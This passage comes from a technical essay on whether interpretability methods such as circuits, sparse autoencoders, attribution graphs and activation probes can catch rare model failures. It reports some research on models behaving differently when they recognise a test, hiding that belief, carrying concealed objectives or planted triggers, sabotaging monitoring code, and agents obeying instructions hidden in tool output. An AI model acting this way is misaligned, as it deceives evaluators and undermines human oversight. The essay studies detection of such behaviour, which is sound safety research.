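where $F_{\text{Binom}}(k; n, p)$ is the chance of at most $k$ successes in $n$ trials that each succeed with probability $p$. Their table gives this example:

| Percentile to bound | Confidence | Margin $\epsilon$ | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9th | 99.9% | 0.0005 | 31,236 |

Running that many pairs is practical for a small model. But the bound doesn't cover the remaining one pair in 1,000, where the divergence could be arbitrarily large. That fraction is a thousand times larger than the rate of a failure that occurs once in a million inputs, so the bound could miss such a failure entirely. To reach the one-in-a-million level, we could use the largest divergence in the sample as the bound. By the rule of three, 95 percent confidence would then take about three million independent pairs.

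The million mixed pairs are not independent because they reuse the same 2,000 inputs. The researchers suggest a conservative count of 1,000 samples. With a margin of 0.005, this count bounds the 99th percentile with about 93 percent confidence.

Every such bound also applies only to the distribution the sample was drawn from, which here consists of a few templates and eight gifts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ask what would happen if the gift were something else, such as an atomic bomb. Even small changes to an input can break the agreement between circuit and model, according to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which therefore looks for circuits that provably match the model throughout a neighborhood of an input.

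### Is the circuit at fault, or the ablation?

With mixed pairing, the indirect-object circuit has an average divergence of 5.15. If the model is certain of its answer, that means the circuit gives the answer a probability of about one in 170. The circuit does badly on typical pairs too, so the mixed results aren't evidence that a circuit can do well on average but badly on its worst pairs.

Much of the mismatch comes from the corrupted sentences. In eight of the ten worst mixed pairs, the circuit's top word is "them", which is a sensible way to finish the corrupted sentence, where, for example, Samuel and Adam go to the garden and Daniel gives a drink to somebody. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the mixing by arguing that, in Wang and colleagues' account, nothing depends on the place or the object, so swapping them should do no harm. But the original ablation never changed the place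 or object, so the search for the circuit never tested the components that carry this information, which mixed pairing replaces.

The mixed figures also contain an inconsistency. For two of the ten worst pairs, the reported divergence and the reported outputs can't both be right. In one of these pairs, Kevin gives Allison a necklace, and "Allison" is the top word for both the model and the circuit. The reported divergence is 13.50, which would require the circuit to give "Allison" a probability of roughly one in 700,000. But the top word in a vocabulary of about 50,000 must have a probability of at least about one in 50,000.

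The original pairing is the fairer test. With it, the indirect-object circuit's average divergence falls by almost 90 percent, to 0.59, but the maximum is still 8.83, 15 times the average. One pair in 1,000 exceeds 3.85. On the ten worst pairs the researchers list, the model names the right person, while the circuit repeats the giver's name. In one case, it has Jacob give a necklace to Jacob. Seven of the ten again involve a kiss or a necklace. But all ten use the same template, in which the two people "had a lot of fun" somewhere, so the wording may matter as much as the gift.

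The docstring circuit shows a similar pattern, with an average of 1.38 and a maximum of 9.97. The greater-than circuit never exceeds 0.60. So the main finding holds for two of the three circuits, although the effect is smaller than the headline numbers suggest.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give further reasons to suspect the ablation. They compared seven earlier studies, no two of which ablated in the same way. When they retested the indirect-object circuit, its score depended on whether they replaced whole components or single connections, and on whether the replacement activations were averages or came from one corrupted sentence. Some combinations gave a median score well above 100 percent, meaning the circuit outperformed the model.

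Miller and colleagues also scored the circuit on individual prompts. The scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. They conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, and urge researchers to report the worst case as well.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, think most of the extreme scores are harmless because the score is a ratio that becomes very large when the full model barely shows the behavior. If corrupting the prompt changes the model's output by 0.001 and the circuit's by 0.1, the ratio is 10,000 percent, although the two changes differ by less than 0.1. This is a good explanation for the outliers that Miller and colleagues found. It doesn't explain the KL results, which involve no such ratio, or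 show that a circuit's error is harmless when it confidently gives the necklace to the wrong person.

### Do unusual inputs use a different mechanism?

A circuit could fail on some inputs because the model handles them in another way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a faithfulness score would reveal this. They took two unrelated tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box, and found circuits for each in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They scored each circuit so that 1 means it matches the full model and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit:

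| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does well on both tasks, and nearly all its connections come from one or both of the single-task circuits. A high score therefore doesn't show that a circuit contains a single mechanism.

A circuit found on one variant of a task can also fail on another variant of the same task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, for example by using sentences with three people instead of two, and checked whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Across three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In one model, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those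 questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

To fix this, they group the examples before averaging. They record how much each connection matters for each example, cluster the examples with similar patterns, and find a separate circuit for each cluster. For the seven pairs of variants that didn't transfer at all, the clustering always put the two variants into different clusters. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

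Grouping could help with an uncommon mechanism if the dataset contains enough examples of it. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may only partly recover a mechanism that few examples use. Their mixtures had 1,000 examples each, so they almost certainly contained no examples of a mechanism that handles one input in a million.

Other researchers infer different mechanisms from differences in the circuits' structure. Wu and colleagues found two groups of sentence templates that both test subject-verb agreement but whose circuits in GPT-2 small shared almost no connections. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) built a circuit for each indirect-object prompt and found that the circuits cluster by prompt format. The clusters depended most on the order of the names in GPT-2 small and on the wording in Pythia, another family of language models.

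Circuits can look different and still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia models. The model sees a string of unrelated words, then the start of the string again, and has to supply the word that came next. The researchers sorted words into bands by how often they occur in the training data and extracted 75 circuits from different bands. Circuits for rarer words were larger and used different connections. Yet circuits from one band worked on the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

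As a check, they trained small models to use two different rules, and their tests detected the difference. So the similarity across word frequencies is probably real, and a rare input doesn't necessarily have its own mechanism. This also makes the small overlap that Wu and colleagues found weak evidence of separate mechanisms. The transfer failures that Rai and colleagues found are stronger evidence, because they show that one circuit can't perform the other's function.

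The word-frequency result doesn't extend very far into rare cases, however. The main analysis excludes the rarest band of words because only 97 usable words remained in it after filtering. Depending on the model, the test could reliably detect only accuracy differences of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, so it would have missed a failure on one copying prompt in 10,000. Testing rare words also didn't amount to testing rare outputs, because the models could usually copy those words correctly.

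Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that one scoring choice makes circuits look better than they are. Many studies keep every outgoing connection from a selected component, including connections that the search rejected. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections.

### Circuits as statistical estimates

The circuit that a search returns also depends on which prompts happened to be in the dataset. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the importance of a connection as a random quantity that varies from prompt to prompt. The search is meant to estimate the average effect of corrupting the connection over every pair of clean and corrupted prompts that the dataset could have included. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the effect across prompts was often about half the mean,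 even when they computed the effect exactly. When they used a popular gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

The researchers then made 100 new datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement, and repeated the search on each. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared only 56 percent of the connections that appeared in either. The researchers tentatively suggest requiring at least 80 percent overlap before calling a circuit stable.

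This check is useful, but a circuit could pass it and still be wrong about rare inputs, because resampling a dataset can't produce prompts that the dataset doesn't contain. Méloux and colleagues suggest that future algorithms could favor connections whose effects vary little between prompts, but this might make the problem worse. If a connection affects only one prompt in a million, the standard deviation of its effect is about 1,000 times the mean, so an algorithm that penalizes variation would be especially likely to delete it. They also mention replacing the mean with robust statistics, but one such statistic, the median, would be zero for this connection.

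A companion paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), extends the idea to explanations in general. It defines an explanation as a simplified model used to answer questions about the network, and scores it by its expected error over a chosen distribution of questions. Researchers could choose a distribution that favors unusual inputs, but they would need some idea of which inputs to favor. The paper also points out that explanations that fit the observed data equally well can disagree by any amount on new data. This is a practical concern for circuits because *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes tasks on which two faithful circuits share few connections.

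Choosing the circuit with the highest faithfulness score doesn't solve this. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran automated searches 30 times per task and compared circuits of the same size from the same method. Sometimes the more faithful circuit did worse on behavior held back for testing.

### Predicting a failure from the circuit

The best evidence in favor of circuits comes from Wang and colleagues, who used theirs to predict when GPT-2 small would go wrong. According to their account, the model finds the answer by noticing which name appears twice. It should therefore struggle if both names appear twice, as in "Mary and John went to the shop. Mary was happy. John gave a drink to". They tested sentences of this kind, along with control sentences in which the extra mention was of John:

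| Sentences | Average logit difference | Model prefers the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the giver (control) | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the recipient | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The error rate rose more than thirtyfold, and the control shows that the extra sentence alone did not cause the increase. This is a real prediction because it specifies a condition for failure that was absent from the original templates. However, Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such simple sentences without the circuit. They also don't fully understand what happens inside the model on these inputs. Taken literally, their account implies that the model has no basis for choosing between two repeated names, yet it chose correctly about three times in four.

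The prediction came from the written description of the circuit. Running the circuit itself gives a different result, as Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, discovered when they tried it on similar sentences:

| Mentions of the recipient | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
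|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The model's performance drops as Mary's name appears more times, but the circuit's performance hardly changes. An engineer who relied on the circuit instead of the model would have missed the drop.

Nainani and colleagues traced the difference to the ablation. In the full model, the heads that detect repeated names receive information about both Mary and John, and a later head divides its attention between the two. Ablation blocks every path into those name-detecting heads except the one from the second "John", so the circuit always suppresses "John" and answers "Mary".

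The ablation causes the circuit's unrealistic success, but only because the circuit lacks connections that the model uses. When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on the new sentences, they found all the original heads, plus additional connections from the repeated mentions of Mary. The original search had left out the paths from other words because they showed little effect on the original templates, where Mary's name appears only once before the answer.

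## Would a full inventory of a model's features cover its rare behavior?

Nainani and colleagues showed that a circuit search misses connections that its prompts don't exercise. Some researchers have hoped to avoid this problem by starting from the model instead of a task. If they could list everything a model can represent, including things it almost never does represent, they wouldn't have to guess which prompts to try.

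Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, wants to be able to make claims like "a model will never lie", which cover every possible input, whereas machine learning usually deals with expected values over a distribution. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) suggests that a complete set of features might provide "a hook to enumerate over". The number of internal states in a network grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so nobody can check them all. But if each state is a combination of features that people can reason about separately, they might be able to check the features instead. Olah calls this idea vague and highly speculative. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described a similar goal of building something like a precise MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings.

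An auditor working through the mail sorter's features would eventually reach the one for pasted error logs, follow its connections, and see that it pushes emails toward "not urgent". The auditor could then predict the missed gas leak before any tenant had pasted a log.

### Why sparse autoencoders neglect rare features

A list of neurons would probably make a poor inventory, because many neurons appear to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that overlaps slightly with the others.

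A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these directions. It rewrites an activation $x$ from the original model as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

$$x \approx x_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active. Most of the $f_i$ are zero on any given token, and a feature "fires" when its $f_i$ is above zero. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, give the standard loss:

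$$L(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and the second penalizes the autoencoder for using many features at once. Training minimizes the average loss over a large body of text. Researchers then read the passages on which each feature fires and name the feature.

A short calculation shows what happens to rare features. Suppose a concept is present with strength $a$ on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and its direction overlaps with no other. Without a dictionary entry for the concept, the autoencoder incurs a loss of $a^2$ on each of those tokens. With an entry, the best choice of activation is $a - \lambda/2$, which leaves a loss of $\lambda a - \lambda^2/4$. Adding the entry therefore reduces the average loss by

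$$p\left(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

Representing a concept that appears on one token in a thousand reduces the loss a million times more than representing an equally strong concept that appears on one token in a billion. The dictionary has a fixed number of entries, so it will include the common concept but probably omit the rare one. This calculation illustrates the Alignment Research Center's point about the "lethality" feature. The sparsity penalty doesn't cause the omission, because it also applies only when the feature fires.

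The autoencoder also trains on few examples of rare concepts. Muhamed and colleagues used some general-purpose autoencoders trained on 2 billion tokens, so a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would have appeared about twice.

### How many features are missing?

In Transformer Circuits Thread's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah discusses an autoencoder that found 13 million features in one of Anthropic's Claude models, including features for some San Francisco neighborhoods. But Claude could also answer questions about individual coffee shops and street intersections, and each neighborhood presumably has at least a hundred of those. Olah infers that the model has at least 100 times as many features as the autoencoder found, which would be more than a billion. Features rarer than some threshold may be impossible to find unless the method becomes far more efficient. Olah calls these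 rare features a kind of "dark matter" because they may be the vast majority but remain invisible.

The argument assumes that Claude has a dedicated feature for what it knows about a coffee shop. Claude might instead combine more general features, and then fewer features would be missing.

Olah also calls the rare features less important because they are uncommon. That seems right for features that represent coffee shops, but a feature that makes a model sabotage its operator's code could be just as uncommon and still matter a great deal.

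According to Muhamed and colleagues, the Anthropic researchers also observed that a dictionary may need a billion features to capture a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. We would expect this if the $k$th most common concept appeared on roughly one token in $k$ and the dictionary added concepts from most to least common.

Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, use "dark matter" differently, to mean the variance in activations that an autoencoder fails to explain. Rare features contribute almost nothing to this variance, so reducing it doesn't necessarily help capture them.

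Larger dictionaries also have drawbacks. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared the features of image models with concepts that people had labeled. They matched each concept to the features that fired on images labeled with it. Then they made pairs of images that differed in one attribute, such as a bird's belly changing from solid to striped, and checked whether the matched features changed as expected. Larger dictionaries improved the matching but tended to do worse on the image pairs, and moderate sizes gave the best balance. The attributes were ordinary visible ones, so the study doesn't measure how well any dictionary covers rare concepts. But it is a reason to doubt that making the dictionary bigger is enough to get a complete and readable list.

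Even a concept in the inventory may go undetected. Klotz and colleagues describe *feature absorption*, in which a general feature stops firing on cases that a more specialized feature covers. For example, a feature named "gas leak" might not fire on some gas leaks.

Anthropic researchers tried to measure this kind of gap, in work that also appears in the Transformer Circuits Thread update. They asked Claude to rate how relevant a concept was to each of 160,000 text snippets, to check how often the matching feature fired when the concept was present. They tried this for four concepts, but the snippets contained too few examples of one, the Golden Gate Bridge, for a measurement. A one-in-a-million trigger would be rarer still, so testing a feature for it will require a deliberate search for examples.

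### Autoencoders built for rare concepts

Muhamed and colleagues made rare concepts more common in an autoencoder's training data. For physics, they started with a sample of 9,200 tokens and retrieved similar passages from a general web corpus, which gave them 13.9 million tokens. They continued training a general-purpose autoencoder on those passages, then checked which words its features tend to promote in the model's output to see which concepts it covered. This specialized autoencoder covered a much higher proportion of the rare words in physics papers than one that continued training on the whole corpus, and many of those words were physics terms.

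They also changed the way the loss is averaged. The *tilted* loss over $N$ examples is

$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right)$$

The tilted loss is close to the ordinary average when $t$ is near zero, and it approaches the largest single loss as $t$ grows. Suppose 999 examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 10. The average is 1.009. With $t = 1$, the tilted loss is about 3.2, and the one bad example gets 89 percent of the weight in updates to the autoencoder. The researchers found that tilting improved the detection of concepts but made control over them somewhat less precise.

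One practical test used specialized autoencoders to remove gender information from a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies. Accuracy on the worst-served group rose by 12.5 percent. But gender is a common concept in biographies, so the physics experiment is better evidence about rare features.

Both techniques work only if the data contains the rare concept. Retrieval also requires someone to supply the first examples, and an auditor who has never thought of error logs wouldn't know to collect them. Specialized autoencoders therefore help most with explaining a rare output that someone has already seen or investigating a suspicion.

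### What attribution graphs leave out

A list of features doesn't explain how they produce an output. In 2025 Anthropic published *attribution graphs*, which trace how one feature influences another on a single prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. To build a graph, researchers replace part of the model's computation with learned features and draw the connections between the active features. They add *error nodes* for whatever the features fail to reproduce. This makes the graph add up to the model's real output, although nobody can interpret the error nodes.

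*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights March 25* (2025), a research digest, lists the method's main limits. The method works reliably on only about 25 percent of the prompts studied, and the circuits it finds represent a fraction of the model's computation. It can't explain how attention selects which earlier words to use. Researchers often have to push features to unnaturally high values to get the effects a graph predicts, which suggests the graph misses some of the causes.

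So the graphs aren't close to explaining everything, even on prompts that researchers chose to study. A rare prompt would probably be harder to explain, because the dictionary is more likely to lack the relevant features. In principle, an engineer could use the error nodes to flag prompts with unusually large errors for inspection, since those prompts must involve something the dictionary doesn't cover. But a small missing feature could change the output without making the errors look unusual.

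According to the digest, the method also can't reliably detect what a model is *not* thinking about, so a graph of an ordinary email would miss how the model handles error logs, just as attribution scores do. But graphs can expose hidden mechanisms that are always active. Anthropic researchers trained a model with a concealed objective and found that features related to it fired on all of the model's replies, so an ordinary prompt was enough to find them.

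### An illustration with a power law

To estimate how complete an inventory would have to be, suppose a model's behavior comes from many separate mechanisms and the $k$th most common is used with frequency proportional to $k^{-1.5}$. The power law comes from the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, which treats a network's knowledge as discrete pieces that the network learns roughly in order of how often they are useful. The exponent of −1.5 is an illustration, not a measurement of any model.

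If researchers understand the $N$ most common mechanisms, the share of uses they can't explain is

$$\frac{\sum_{k>N} k^{-1.5}}{\sum_{k\ge 1} k^{-1.5}} \approx \frac{2/\sqrt{N}}{2.612}$$

A list of the top million mechanisms would miss about 0.077% of uses, or roughly 8 in 10,000. The most common missing mechanism accounts for only about one use in 2.6 billion, but there are so many missing mechanisms that together they are fairly common. If a typical answer involved 1,000 independent uses, more than half of all answers would involve at least one mechanism that nobody understood.

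Progress is also slow, because each tenfold reduction in the unexplained share requires understanding 100 times as many mechanisms. Reducing that share to one use in a million would require understanding about 590 billion mechanisms.

The result depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of −2, the million most common mechanisms would leave only about 6 in 10 million uses unexplained. With an exponent of −1 and a billion mechanisms in total, they would leave about 32 percent of uses unexplained. Judging how complete an inventory is therefore requires some idea of how quickly the frequencies fall.

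An average score might not reveal the gap. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* speculates that someone could destroy 95 percent of the circuits in GPT-4, a large OpenAI model from 2023, without changing its output distribution much, because the remaining 5 percent might get many of the most common predictions roughly right. The same damage might be obvious in the much smaller GPT-2. If so, an explanation with the same average error could be much less complete for a larger model.

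On the other hand, most unexplained uses would be harmless. The tail presumably consists mostly of street corners, minor celebrities and memorized phrases. And some rare failures come from common features that rarely occur together. The mail sorter might have a feature for error logs and another for gas, both fairly common and both on the auditor's list, and fail only when the two occur together. A list of 13 million features has about 84 trillion possible pairs, so the auditor would have to understand how features interact as well as what each one represents.

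### Should researchers still aim for a complete explanation?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases where no simple rule works. They say an explanation short enough for people to understand will drop those cases first, and that those cases are often the risky ones.

This argument is directly about rare behavior, and it is strong against any short explanation. It is weaker against an inventory, which could be as long as necessary. An auditor could search a list of a billion features for the dangerous ones without keeping them all in mind. Hendrycks and Hiscott separately argue that a leading model's weights take up terabytes, which nobody is likely to condense into a paragraph. That argument concerns whether people can understand the whole model, including its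 ordinary behavior.

They also cite earlier research. Google DeepMind, for example, took months to identify the components behind one task in a model called Chinchilla. That is an argument about effort, but those components also did worse when the task's format changed slightly, which is evidence that the explanation was incomplete on unfamiliar inputs.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather systems instead of molecules. They have used this approach to make models more honest and harder to attack. But researchers who use it are also looking for regularities, only at a higher level, so they could overlook exceptions too, and the edge-case argument doesn't favor this approach over mechanistic work.

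Google DeepMind's team reached a less sweeping conclusion. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues announce a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and toward problems where they can measure progress. Nanda (2025) explains the change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team had spent the first half of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, without learning much about whether the autoencoders were useful. When the team then tried them on concrete tasks, they were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses about what a model was doing. Simpler methods such as linear probes did better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

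Nanda also cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had appeared perfectly aligned in tests because it recognized that they were tests. Researchers took the difference between the model's activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted it. The model then seemed to stop treating the evaluation as a test, even though the researchers had nothing close to a complete explanation.

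These arguments are mainly about usefulness and speed of feedback, while Nanda's doubts about guarantees bear more directly on rare behavior. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda sees no realistic prospect of understanding enough of a model's messy details to give the robust guarantees that some people want. A guarantee has to cover rare behavior too, and the unexplained details could be the ones that cause a rare failure.

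Choosing tasks with measurable results may also steer researchers away from rare behavior. A team can find out within weeks whether a method detects harmful requests in a test set of a few thousand. By the rule of three, such a test is far too small to rule out failures that occur once in a million queries. The approach works better for rare outputs that somebody has already caught. In Nanda's example, a model puts a serious security flaw into monitoring code, and investigators need to establish whether the model was confused or acting deliberately.

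A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that the most important scientific breakthroughs rarely came with a plan for their use. Newton and Darwin, for example, could not have foreseen how their theories would change the world. This is a fair defense of curiosity-driven research, but it is no particular reason to expect a complete account of neural networks to be possible.

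Anthropic's team, which had done the most to promote the ambitious program, has also moved from trying to fully understand models toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and other work is more urgent. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch trouble. Incidents of real misconduct also need to be investigated.

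Most of this concerns urgency and feasibility. The move means that fewer people are trying to build an inventory, but it doesn't show that one would fail to cover rare behavior.

One of Anthropic's newer methods doesn't need a fixed list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. A description can name a coffee shop that has no entry in any feature dictionary. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, such descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. However, training rewards accurate reconstruction, so descriptions may still leave out small, rare components of an activation that add too little to the reward. The method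 also needs an existing activation to describe, so it is better suited to explaining or monitoring behavior than to predicting it.

### The best reply for the ambitious program

Defenders of a complete explanation can answer the argument from edge cases with a different analogy from physics. Olah points out that the ideal gas law works well until the gas condenses, and that predicting such exceptions requires a more detailed theory. A high-level account of a model's behavior is likely to fail in the same way, without warning, when conditions differ from those in which researchers developed it. The best chance of predicting a failure that nobody has seen is probably to understand the underlying mechanism.

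Olah also suggests that rare features may not have to be found one at a time, because many features belong to families. For example, some language models seem to have neurons for a particular word in a particular language, and these vary systematically with the word and the language. Someone who understood the family could infer what a rare member does from the common ones. This might work for features that represent street corners in San Francisco, but it would help less with a planted trigger, which need not resemble anything else in the model.

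The objection that a full inventory would take too much work is also getting weaker as AI systems do more of that work. Olah discussed the possibility of automating it in 2023, along with the worry that the system doing the audit might not be trustworthy.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata questions the need for sparse autoencoders and argues that researchers misread the main evidence for superposition. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. Models with trillions of parameters gave similar results.

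If this is right, it removes one of the main obstacles to a complete inventory. A sparse autoencoder learns its features from data and will miss those that hardly ever appear. Neurons are already part of the model, so all of them can be listed, including any that fire once in a billion tokens.

The descriptions of the neurons could still be incomplete. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so 2 to 4 percent would be 40,000 to 80,000 that nobody understands. Researchers infer the labels for the rest largely from the text on which the neurons fire. Cammarata describes neurons that grow offshoots during training, such as one that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". An offshoot that responds only to a rare phrase might not fire on any of the text researchers sample. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a case from 2021 in which researchers found a clear pattern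 in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, an earlier language model. In a different dataset, the sentences that most strongly activated the neuron no longer fit that pattern.

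## Can probes pick out rare behavior without too many false alarms?

A company that only wants an alarm for missed gas leaks doesn't need an inventory of features. It could collect emails that the mail sorter wrongly marked "not urgent", add emails that it sorted correctly, and train a probe to distinguish them. The probe would use activations that the model already computes, so running it on every email would take almost no extra compute. But when the bad emails are rare, even a good probe can raise thousands of false alarms for each real one.

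### How a probe becomes an alarm

Suppose email $i$ has $n_i$ tokens, and $x_{i,j}$ is the model's activation at token $j$ in some middle layer. The simplest linear probe scores each token with a weight vector $w$, averages the scores, and adds a constant $b$:

$$s_i = b + \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} w^\top x_{i,j}$$

Training picks the $w$ and $b$ that minimize the cross-entropy loss

$$-\sum_i \big[\ell_i \log \sigma(s_i) + (1-\ell_i)\log(1-\sigma(s_i))\big]$$

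where $\ell_i$ is 1 for a bad email and 0 for a harmless one, and $\sigma$ converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. This is ordinary logistic regression with activations as inputs. If there are far fewer bad emails than harmless ones, engineers can weight the bad ones more heavily so that both groups count equally.

The engineers then choose a threshold, and the probe flags any case whose score exceeds it. The *detection rate* is the share of bad cases that the probe flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

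### What AUROC leaves out

Researchers usually summarize a probe with a number that doesn't depend on any threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random bad case gets a higher score than a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC of 0.99, which most people would call excellent, can still mean many false alarms when bad emails are rare. Suppose one email in 100,000 is bad, so a million emails contain about 10 bad ones. If 1 percent of the harmless emails outrank every bad one, and the bad ones outrank all the rest, the AUROC is 0.99. A reviewer who starts from the highest score then has to read about 10,000 harmless emails before reaching the first bad one.

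Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found milder versions of this in real monitors. One monitor used both activations and the words of the prompt to recognize high-stakes conversations. It had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64 percent of those conversations at a threshold meant to keep false positives within 5 percent. Another predicted whether an AI agent would obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. It had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Those two results are not quite comparable, because the AUROC is for single runs while each case groups up to ten runs. The 38 cases were also two short of the minimum Gao had set in advance.

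A probe with a higher AUROC can catch fewer cases and raise more false alarms. When Gao retrained a probe to rank well where false positives are low, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. But at a threshold meant for 10 percent false positives, its detection rate rose from 78 to 81 percent and its false-positive rate fell from 8.7 to 6.7 percent. The same approach failed at 5 percent, where detection dropped from 72 to 57 percent.

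### One bad case in 100,000

Let $p$ be the share of cases that are bad, $t$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are correct, called the *precision*, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose one email in 100,000 is bad and the probe catches 90 percent of them. Per million emails, the company can expect:

| False-positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
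|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 10,000 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | about 1 in 110 |
| 0.01% | 9 | 100 | about 1 in 12 |
| 0.001% (one in 100,000) | 9 | 10 | 47% |

For about half of the probe's alarms to be correct, its false-positive rate must be roughly as low as the rate of the behavior. Counting alarms is also a poor way to estimate how often the behavior occurs. If the false-positive rate were 1.01 percent instead of 1 percent, the company would get 100 extra false alarms per million emails, far more than the nine correct ones.

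The table is optimistic because it holds detection at 90 percent as the threshold rises. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean AUROC above 0.91, but the best probe caught only 43 percent of high-stakes cases at a 1 percent false-positive rate. The best language-model monitor in the paper caught 55 percent. With 43 percent detection, about one alarm in 2,300 would be correct, and a stricter threshold would catch even fewer cases.

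By the rule of three, showing with 95 percent confidence that the false-positive rate is as low as one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 independent harmless cases. With only that many, none can set off the alarm, so the company would have to set the threshold at the highest score among them, and it still wouldn't know how many bad emails would score higher. One of Gao's experiments had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few to certify even a 10 percent rate, so the alarm stayed off.

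False alarms also accumulate when a probe checks the same task repeatedly. If each of $n$ independent checks has a false-positive rate of $f$, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-(1-f)^n$. Ten checks at 5 percent give a 40 percent chance. If an agent takes 1,000 steps per task, a probe with a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 at each step would raise a false alarm on about 1 percent of harmless tasks.

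How much false alarms matter depends on what an alarm triggers. Blocking 10,000 harmless emails would be unacceptable, but having a second model read them might cost very little. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using probes as a first filter, and Google DeepMind tested a similar setup in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). When the probe was uncertain, about 8 percent of the time, a Gemini model decided instead. The combination made fewer errors than either one alone, although the error bars were wide.

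A second filter with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent would reduce the 10,000 false alarms to 10 if the two filters made unrelated mistakes. That is doubtful, since a harmless email that sounds dangerous could trigger both. The second filter also can't catch a bad email that the first one scored as clearly harmless.

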